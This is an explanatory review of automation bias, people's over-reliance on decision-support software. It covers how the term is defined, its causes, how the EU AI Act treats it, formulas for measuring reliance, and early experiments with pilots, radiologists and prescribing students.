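# Automation Bias in Decision Support: Definition, Measurement and the Case for Regulating Design Before Strong Evidence

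## What automation bias means

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount, or never look for, information that contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and researchers have since studied it in medicine, the military, hiring and public administration. It usually occurs with decision-support systems, which are software that gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals and public bodies keep a person in charge partly to catch the software's mistakes, and a person who relies on the software too much will miss some of them.

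A radiologist shows automation bias when she grades a mammogram correctly, then doubts herself and enters the wrong grade that her software suggests. Dratsch and colleagues tested how readily radiologists follow such suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats their study as the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers simulated the AI, these figures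 measure how radiologists respond to what they believe is machine advice, not how often a working product misleads its users.

A person makes a commission error by following wrong automated advice, and an omission error by failing to notice or act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a radiologist makes an omission error if she passes over a tumour because the software didn't mark it. Some cases fit neither label neatly. If the software wrongly rates a scan as normal and she accepts the rating, she has made a commission error because the rating is advice, but the result is a missed finding. These cases have some practical importance. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper on the risks of machine learning in medicine, reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

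### From the cockpit to a general term

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work on how pilots use automated cockpit aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes their definition at length. It includes both a habit of mind and the resulting errors of omission and commission. The habit is using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Mosier and Skitka wrote that in a commission error people "inappropriately" follow an automated directive. They didn't say what would make following it appropriate, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

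Later authors kept different parts of this definition. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), put trust and attention at the centre. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, draw on them to describe automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible, so that blind trust often replaces the search for information. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on health care, shorten the definition to "the tendency to over-rely on automation", which leaves out the user's beliefs and the search for information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, restores part of what they dropped by defining automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs "while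 discounting contradictory information".

These definitions classify the same behaviour differently. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion after carefully examining an ambiguous image has followed bad advice, and might well count as over-reliant under the short definition. She falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because she has discounted nothing, and outside Mosier and Skitka's account because she did not let the software replace her own search. If a colleague approves fifty suggestions without opening the images and all fifty happen to be right, he has made no error, but he is the clearest example of the habit that Mosier and Skitka had in mind.

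### Neighbouring ideas

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that one expects to work. Researchers look for it by comparing how many malfunctions people detect when automation runs a task with how many they detect when they do the task by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch the errors of an imperfect system when it has been generally reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias, by contrast, concerns how people use a system's output in a decision. The two overlap in omission errors. A pilot who misses a fault because no alarm sounded has both stopped watching and relied on the aid to identify what needed attention. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore proposed to treat them as overlapping products of the same attentional processes.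 The separate terms are still useful because a clinician can read every recommendation attentively and still trust it too much.

Anchoring is an older and broader concept. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that people's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The number can come from a colleague, a referral letter or a spinning wheel, so anchoring does not require a machine. Rosbach and colleagues looked for it by asking 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They interpret this as anchoring and cite work that treats anchoring as one facet of automation bias. But their four conditions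 varied only the AI support and the time pressure. No expert saw the same number from a human colleague, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect is specific to machines or would occur with any second opinion.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished between misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, disuse is neglect or under-use, and abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. Automation bias is a form of misuse, but misuse also covers behaviour that involves no advice, such as leaving an autopilot on in conditions it wasn't designed for.

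Researchers study disuse as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is demonstrably more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, trusting a tool too much until its first visible failure and too little afterwards. How the two tendencies combine is unsettled. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether they might cancel each other out and find no answer in the psychology literature.

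### Why people over-rely

Skitka and her colleagues stressed the role of effort in automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, quotes their view that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". People can finish a task by accepting a suggestion, whereas checking it takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment that fits this account. In it, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

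The same experiment also supports a different cause, the belief that the machine knows better. Participants with more favourable attitudes toward AI corrected fewer errors. In John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 account of the mechanism, people tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The pathologists partly fit this account, since those with more professional experience, and those who were more confident when they worked alone, depended less on the AI. But higher confidence during the AI-assisted round went with more dependence, perhaps because agreement with the software made people feel surer of their answers. Some clinicians worry that chatbots will strengthen the belief that the machine knows better, because fluent, assured language can convey more certainty than the content warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found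 no study that tested it directly.

A third proposed cause comes from research on groups. People put in less effort when they share a task, and they may treat an automated aid as a partner who has taken on part of the job. On this account, the radiologist checks less carefully because she thinks of the image as already read once. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both kinds of error as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the clinician's judgement to the system. If this is right, making people answerable for the accuracy of their decisions should help, and Skitka and colleagues reported that it did.

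Parasuraman and Manzey favoured limited attention as the explanation for automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier find that psychologists now treat it as the main explanation, though not the only one. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling well. The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases the bias, as it should if limited attention is the cause. Rosbach and colleagues found that time limits increased the experts' dependence on the AI and made the resulting errors larger, but not more frequent. They also cite one earlier experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less. Some researchers have also found automation bias in people who had only one task, which limited attention explains poorly. In those settings, the difficulty of checking the output may matter more.

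How to reduce the bias depends on which of these causes is responsible. Lighter workloads should help if attention is the problem, but do little if the user believes the software is better than she is. Who can act also depends on the cause, since a software company controls the interface and instructions, while the hospital controls staffing, training and accountability.

### Bias or reasonable trust

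Calling the tendency a bias implies that people depart from some standard of good reasoning. But following a reliable aid is often the best thing a person can do, even if anyone who follows a fallible aid will sometimes make mistakes as a result.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a clinician working alone gets 80 of every 100 cases right and the software gets 95 right. Their mistakes are unrelated, and she cannot tell which of the software's suggestions are wrong. If she always follows the software, she makes 5 errors instead of 20. All 5 are commission errors, and in about 4 of them she would have been right without help. Researchers call it a negative consultation when a correct first answer becomes wrong after the person sees the system's advice. Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by the rate of negative consultations, and by that measure she shows the bias. But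 always following the software also removes about 19 of her original 20 errors, and she would do worse if she overrode it at random.

The same problem arises when the answer is a number. Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark that a person should generally give half the weight to advice that is well intentioned and independent of her own estimate. In most experiments, people move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. General practitioners who received AI assessments of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way, and the pathologists gave their AI nearly equal weight, so both groups were close to the benchmark. But half is the right weight only when the person and the adviser are about equally accurate. If the variance of the software's errors is a quarter of the person's, the best weight on the software is four fifths. So the weight alone cannot show a bias. A better test is whether people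 give bad advice as much weight as good advice when they have the means to tell the two apart.

People often do have the means to recognize a wrong suggestion, which is the best reason for keeping the word "bias". Ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists in the mammogram experiment some ground for trust. But they could still see the images, and the very experienced readers rejected wrong suggestions far more often than the beginners did, so at least some of those images contained enough information to show the suggestion was wrong. A good track record can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that is given a kind of case absent from its training data and continues to predict a low risk of cancer with the same confidence. The clinician's check is most useful in such unusual cases, though her trust in the system is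 based on ordinary ones.

Both sides need a standard of appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Nobody can meet that standard perfectly without already knowing the answers. A fairer test is whether the person missed an error that a competent colleague would have caught with the same information and a reasonable amount of time. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* comes close to this test by reserving the term "commission error" for clinicians who follow wrong advice despite having contradictory clinical information. This narrower definition excludes clinicians who had no other information available, but also those who lacked it because they never looked, which is the behaviour that worried Mosier and Skitka.

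### What a regulator's definition commits it to

The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier call this definition of automation bias legally expedient but scientifically simplified. It combines two different things. Automatic reliance describes how a person uses advice, even if the advice is correct, while over-reliance means relying on it more than is right, and the Act does not specify how much is right. Because the requirement concerns awareness, a developer may conclude that a notice to the user is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because the Act also requires oversight to be effective.

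A regulator that defines automation bias by its outcomes, as people following wrong advice, can ask for error rates. It then needs many cases with known correct answers, because a single mistaken decision rarely proves that the software's advice caused the mistake. Pathology can usually supply such cases, but other fields cannot. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose developer promises that it will select candidates from minority groups at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. If the system picks 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio is 75% and the developer has broken its promise. But an employer may still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law need not accept the developer's threshold. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can say whether the human reviewer deferred too much to the system.

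Defining the problem by process avoids this. A regulator can require software to display the evidence for and against a recommendation, and an inspector can check from the records whether users opened that evidence and how long they spent on it, without knowing whether the recommendation was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could use time stamps as signs of inattention. But a user may open all the evidence and defer anyway, so a system can pass the inspection while its users still accept bad advice.

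A definition that counts only the errors users make by following wrong advice also carries a risk, because a developer can reduce those errors by making users doubt everything, for example with constant warnings that the output may be unreliable. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act may give developers an incentive to do this. Users would then reject some correct advice, which would harm the organisation using the system and the people whose cases it decides. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that lawmakers might accept this harm to keep humans in control of decisions. A regulator that wants appropriate reliance instead has to count both kinds of error, which means testing users on cases where the software is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

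## How automation bias is measured

Measuring automation bias requires knowing what a person would have decided without the system. Researchers cannot observe this once the person has seen the advice, so they estimate it, either by having the person answer before the advice appears or by giving the same cases to people who work without the system. Both methods can overstate or understate the bias.

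### Answering twice

In the most common design, a person answers a question alone, sees the system's advice and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found this sequence in 20 of 22 studies.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this method with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Participants looked at X-rays of an arm or hand and said whether anything was wrong, then answered again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. After working through all the images in an examination, they gave an overall answer, saw the AI's verdict with a percentage confidence, and could change their answer once more. The researchers can therefore see when participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one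 after the AI's verdict, and when they corrected a mistake.

Comparing group averages cannot show these individual changes of mind. But giving a first answer may affect the second, because people tend to defend a view they have just stated. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a study of breast ultrasound, compared a sequential reading of this kind with an independent reading. Answers stayed much closer to the unaided assessment in the sequential reading, perhaps because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing view. Sequential experiments may therefore underestimate how far the same advice would move people who had not yet answered.

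Requiring users to answer before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes them think first. Researchers test cognitive forcing as a remedy for automation bias, so a study that uses it to measure the bias may also reduce it. The method also misses the radiologist who would barely have looked at the image if the AI's finding had been on the screen from the start, because she has to look at the image to give her first answer.

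The two-week break in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment avoids some of these problems by removing most of the pressure to be consistent. But a pathologist who was right in the first session may still be wrong in the second simply because she judged the image differently that day. No group estimated the images twice without AI, so the count of overturned answers includes an unknown number of these errors.

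### Comparing people with and without the system

Researchers don't need a first answer if they randomly assign people to work with or without the system. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their errors is probably due to the system. Researchers can also have each person do some cases with the system and others without it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, used the second arrangement. They gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system and nine fictional patients each. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The software checked nothing for three patients, correctly warned about the dangerous medicine for another three, and missed it for the remaining three while warning about a safe one. The researchers randomised which patients fell into which condition,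 so the cases without checking provided an unaided baseline, meaning how well the same or comparable people do on the same cases without the system.

This design can detect a student who stops looking for errors because she thinks the software is looking for them. However, it shows only net effects. If people get 60 of 100 cases right alone and 30 right with the system, the advice may have turned 30 right answers into wrong ones, or it may have turned 40 wrong and led people to correct 10 others. Researchers can tell these apart only if they have two answers from the same person on the same case.

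Readers can also judge every case in both conditions, with a break in between. The radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had six weeks between reading mammograms without AI and reading them with it. Comparing each reader with herself removes differences in skill between groups. However, she may still remember a striking image. If everybody works unaided first, any benefit of practice will also look like a benefit of the AI.

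Comparisons are much less reliable when users decide when to use the system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this problem in a screening programme. Before choosing which software to read an examination in, radiologists could see on their worklists whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to another program for the rest. This would put more of the easy cases in the AI group, so a raw comparison of error rates would favour the AI. The researchers learned of the habit from feedback sessions and changed their analysis.

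### Planting wrong advice

A good system makes too few mistakes to study in a short experiment. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, a participant who reads 50 cases will see one error on average. Researchers therefore plant wrong advice among correct advice, as in the mammogram experiment. They can combine planted errors with either of the designs above.

Planting errors in the system's advice lets researchers choose which mistakes people encounter. Lyell and colleagues used missed warnings to test for omission errors and false alarms to test for commission errors. They also used prescriptions that were unambiguously dangerous, so a student who prescribed the drug could not defend it as clinical judgement. A pharmacist independently rated how serious each dangerous prescription was.

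Researchers can instead use a real system that makes its own mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues trained an AI on one collection of breast cancer images and then used it on images from that collection and two others. About half of its outputs were highly accurate, while the rest contained many errors. These mistakes resemble those pathologists might meet at work, but the researchers had less control over how many there were and how easy they were to spot.

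### Counting the errors

Suppose people judge 1,000 cases, and the system gives the right answer in 900 and the wrong answer in 100.

| | Cases | Right when working alone | Right with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 900 | 740 | 855 |
| System wrong | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 885 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 88.5%. With the system, users gain 115 correct answers where its advice is right and lose 30 where its advice is wrong. Automation bias causes those 30 errors, and an evaluation that reports only overall accuracy will not show them.

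To count individual changes of mind, assume also that the questions are yes-or-no and that nobody abandons an answer the system agrees with. All 30 lost cases are then negative consultations. The rate is

$$\text{negative consultation rate}=\frac{\text{right first answers that become wrong after wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with advice}}$$

which is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Rosbach and colleagues also divided by all aided cases, and their rate was about 7%. But one could reasonably divide by the 100 cases with wrong advice, which gives 30%, or by the 60 cases in which people had a right answer to lose, which gives 50%. All these figures describe the same behaviour. If the system made twice as many mistakes and people reacted to each in the same way, the 3% would become 6% and the 50% would not change. The 50% is therefore the better measure of how susceptible people are, while the 3% is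 closer to what a hospital wants to know about a particular product.

The commission error rate needs a baseline because people make some of the same mistakes on their own:

$$\text{excess commission errors}=\text{share who make the advised mistake with the system}-\text{share who make it without the system}$$

Both shares refer to the cases in which the system's advice is wrong. In the example, people are wrong in 70 of these cases with the system and 40 without it, so the excess is 30 percentage points. Counting all 70 as automation bias would include 40 errors that people would have made anyway. For the prescribing students, the two shares were 64.3% and 7.4%, an excess of 56.9 percentage points.

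The formula for omission errors has the same form, but it covers only cases with a real problem that the system fails to flag:

$$\text{excess omission errors}=\text{share of unflagged problems missed with the system}-\text{share of the same problems missed without it}$$

The students missed 77.8% of the dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to warn them and 49.1% when they had no checking software. Lyell and colleagues describe this as 28.7% more errors, meaning percentage points. Omission errors were about 58% higher than without the software.

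Whether a system helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Let $e$ be its error rate. Let $u_R$ and $u_W$ be people's unaided accuracy on the cases where the system is right and wrong, and let $a_R$ and $a_W$ be their accuracy on the same cases with its advice. The change in overall accuracy is

$$\text{gain}=(1-e)(a_R-u_R)-e(u_W-a_W)$$

In the example, people gain about 12.8 percentage points on cases where the system is right and lose 30 points on cases where it is wrong. If those accuracies stay fixed, the net gain reaches zero when $e$ is about 30%, and beyond that people would do better alone. The accuracies would probably change, since people who keep seeing mistakes are likely to follow the system less. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If each error caused by wrong advice did more than about four times the harm of each error prevented by right advice,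 the system would do more harm than good even with an error rate of 10%.

### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

Measuring appropriate reliance takes two numbers, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair in 2023 that counts only cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

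$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

In the example, people received right advice after 160 wrong first answers and corrected 115 of those answers, or 72%. They received wrong advice after 60 right first answers and kept 30 of them, or 50%. Somebody who always followed the system would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and somebody who always ignored it would score the reverse. To do well on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad.

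A combined score can improve even when people get no better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the combined score, overall appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

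*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. In the example, the ratio is 72% divided by 50%, or about 1.4. Any value above 1 means people follow right advice more often than wrong advice. However, someone who followed 14% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice would have about the same ratio while ignoring most of the system's advice.

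Other common measures capture how much people rely on the system, whether or not that reliance is justified. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes her answer to match. In the example, these are 92.5% and 66%. The agreement fraction is high mostly because people and the system often reach the same answer independently.

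Researchers also use "over-reliance" for different quantities, so a reader comparing figures across studies has to check the formula first. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person over-relies whenever her final answer is wrong after wrong advice, even if she was already wrong before seeing it. By that definition, people in the example over-rely in 70 of the 100 cases with wrong advice. Another formula in the same review divides the number of right answers that became wrong by the number of all initial disagreements, which gives 30 out of 220, or 14%.

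### Too much reliance or the wrong reliance

The people in the example got 88.5% of cases right with the system but would have got 90% right by always copying it, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet 70 of their 115 errors came from cases where the system was wrong, which the traditional view counts as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to this contradiction in published experiments and trace it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance.

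One proposal defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree, and compares it with the reliance of a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the system's advice. People in the example followed the system in 145 of 220 disagreements, or 66%. If nothing in the cases indicated who was right, a rational decision-maker would follow the system every time, because it was right in 160 of the disagreements. If the cases showed perfectly who was right, a rational decision-maker would follow it only in those 160, or 73%. Under both extreme assumptions, people relied on the system too little, even though they lost 30 right answers by following its wrong advice.

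Guo and colleagues also separate losses caused by relying too much or too little on the system from those caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Suppose again that the evidence in each case shows perfectly whether the person or the system is right. An ideal judge would get 960 cases right, 75 more than the people did. If she could follow the system only 145 times, as they did, she would choose 145 cases in which it was right and get 945 right overall. So 15 of the 75 lost cases come from following the system too rarely, and 60 from following it in the wrong cases. Urging people to trust the system more, or less, would do little about those 60. People would need better evidence about each case, or more reason to examine it.

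The rational benchmark for this method is hard to find because it depends on how much a perfect reasoner could learn from an X-ray or a patient's history, which researchers usually have to estimate. The simpler counts need only the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer.

### When the answer is a number

People who estimate a quantity can move part of the way toward the advice, so researchers measure how far they move. If $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, then

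$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice. If she overshoots and answers 50%, the weight is 1.5, and researchers often cut such values back to 1. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

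$$\text{normalised reliance}=\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

This version ignores direction, so the pathologist gets 0.75 whether she answers 50% or 35%.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted negative consultations, treating an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They chose 25% because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. The rule reflects a real clinical decision, but it can count a small shift as an error but not a much larger one. If the true value is 30% and the AI's estimate is 20%, a pathologist who moves from 26% to 24% has made an automation bias error, whereas one who moves from 80% to 30% when the true value is 80% has not. The researchers therefore also measured how far the overturned estimates were from the true values.

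### Watching how people check

Error counts don't show whether a person examined the evidence before accepting a recommendation. Researchers assess this by recording the person's behavior, which they can do even when there is no agreed right answer. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based hiring, used the time participants spent on each level of the software, the number of clicks and the number of pages visited as indicators of how thoroughly they verified its output.

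These measures don't always agree. In the study's first task, participants warned about system errors spent about half as long as the control group on the main level of the software (121 seconds against 234). But they spent longer on its detail view (74 seconds against 48) and clicked more often on both. The time on the main level alone would suggest that the warning made people less careful, while the other figures suggest that they checked more carefully.

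In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. Time spent reading a system's explanation of its own advice is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the advice independently.

Eye tracking gives a more detailed record, showing where a person looks and for how long. If the software fails to mark a tumour, eye tracking can show whether a radiologist never looked at it or looked straight at it and moved on. In earlier experiments, some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information that contradicted it, which Lyell and colleagues describe as "looking but not seeing". A record of clicks or eye movements can therefore show that someone failed to check, but not that she thought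 about what she saw.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how far they trust a system is much easier than building cases with known answers, and researchers often do both. But asking about trust measures an attitude rather than reliance, which is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much, and may report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them.

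How much people say they rely on an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between the two was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust and acceptance for each recommendation. Their 68 participants, mostly nurses, read short fictional cases, accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. The ratings included a question about how likely they were to act on the advice. Trust was about 0.8 points lower when the recommendation was wrong, but participants still accepted half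 of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). Because these figures are averages, they don't show that any particular participant recognised an error and accepted it anyway, but they do show that lower trust doesn't guarantee rejection.

Confidence ratings can also mislead. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, including when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A hospital evaluating the tool with a satisfaction survey would have counted those cases as successes.

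### What can distort the results

Planted error rates are often far higher than a working product's would be. The recommendations in the nurses' experiment were wrong in 11 of 21 cases, and the radiographers' AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. If the people in the invented example used a system that erred in 11 of 21 cases and responded to right and wrong advice as before, their accuracy would be about 61% with the system and 71% without it, a loss of nearly 10 points instead of the earlier gain of 8.5. Researchers should therefore report results separately for right and wrong advice, so that readers can weight them by the error rate they expect in practice.

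Weighting solves only part of the problem, because the error rate also changes how people behave. Frequent mistakes make people wary, so an experiment with many errors may underestimate how readily users would accept a rare one. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, then gave them faulty alerts in half the cases that had alerts. Students who noticed may have stopped believing the description. The order of correct and incorrect advice matters too. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, while the nurses saw four correct recommendations and then two wrong ones.

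Whether people see the AI's output before or after making their own judgment can also limit how far a result applies. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, most commercial algorithms have been validated either as second readers, whose output appears after the radiologist has read the scan, or as concurrent readers, whose output is available from the start. An experiment in which people answer first resembles second-reader use. It provides little evidence about hospitals that show the AI's findings immediately, which several studies have found to be faster.

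Results also depend on which cases the system gets wrong. A real system may fail mostly on poor images and unusual diseases, where people working alone also do badly and so have fewer right answers to lose. A researcher who plants errors in easy cases gives people more right answers to lose but also makes the errors easier to catch. If people in the example had been right alone in 90 of the 100 cases with wrong advice, and had still given up half of their right answers, they would have lost 45 instead of 30. The nurses never gave an unaided answer, so nobody knows how many of the 374 wrong recommendations matched a mistake they would have made themselves.

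Most participants also have little reason to care about the outcome. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. The prescribing students received two movie vouchers. The nurses used an accept-or-reject screen with no patient involved, and won or lost ten points on each case. People with little at stake may accept advice to finish sooner. They may also override it more freely than a clinician who would have to defend that choice to a colleague or a court.

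Low stakes may make participants careless, but knowing they are being tested probably makes them more careful. Lyell and colleagues presented their task as an evaluation of a new system and told the students always to check alerts against a drug reference. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right, which clinicians rarely learn so quickly at work. An experiment that combines low stakes with observation could therefore overestimate or underestimate automation bias.

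Few of these designs can show that people over-rely on the system because it is a machine. To test that, a researcher would give two groups the same wrong advice, telling one that it came from software and the other that it came from a colleague. Suppose the advice led the software group to get 30 answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right, and the colleague group 25. Only 5 of the 30 errors would be specific to automation, and the rest would reflect how people treat advice in general. A hospital would still have to address all 30, because wrong decisions harm patients whatever their cause. But the comparison would help it choose a remedy, since teaching staff about the limits of AI might prevent only the 5 errors specific to automation.

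## Experiments in cockpits, clinics and public offices before modern AI

The early experiments on automation bias used simple aids, such as a text box announcing events in a simulated cockpit, marks on a mammogram and pop-up alerts in prescribing software. Users could have checked each aid against better evidence, so researchers could ask whether people would have done better without it, and in which cases.

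### A simulated flight task

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that monitored the system, announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

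Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none. Skitka gives no baseline for these commission errors, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. But the group totals imply that the unaided students got nearly all six of the events with wrong instructions right, so the aid probably caused almost all of the errors.

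The aid still improved performance overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave about 83 right responses and students without it about 72. This gain of 11 outweighed the loss of about six on the events where the aid failed, so the aided group got 88.7 of the 100 events right and the unaided group 83.7. The abstract of the 1999 paper emphasises that people without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the total. This advantage depended on how often the aid failed. If it had failed on 24 events instead of 12, and students had reacted in the same way, the aided group would have finished about three events behind.

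The students' answers to a questionnaire fit the idea that people treat an aid as a partner who shares the work. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. However, they answered after the task, so some may have been describing how they had just behaved. Skitka found a similar pattern in a second experiment with 144 students, who followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

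Airline pilots made the same kind of error as undergraduates in a simplified cockpit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alert system falsely announced a fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Because their actions contradicted their own judgment, this is better evidence of bias than if they had only disagreed with the researchers about what to do.

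False memories may help explain the mismatch. In a simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of highly computerised aircraft tended to "remember" cues they expected but had not seen. A pilot who believes she saw the other fire indicators will not realise that she skipped the check. The false fire alarm experiment had no comparison group without the alert system, but Aviation Today also reports a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the problem automatically.

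### Missing marks on mammograms

In the early 2000s, British researchers tested software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty film readers assessed 180 cases with and without the marks, which made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they cleared. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it misses one.

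Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, put together a harder set of 60 cases. It contained 30 cancers, of which the software had marked 11 in the wrong place and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from the earlier trial assessed the set with the software's output. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, so few that the researchers suspected the cases were too difficult. To check this, they gave the same films to 19 other readers without the software's output, who recalled 68%.

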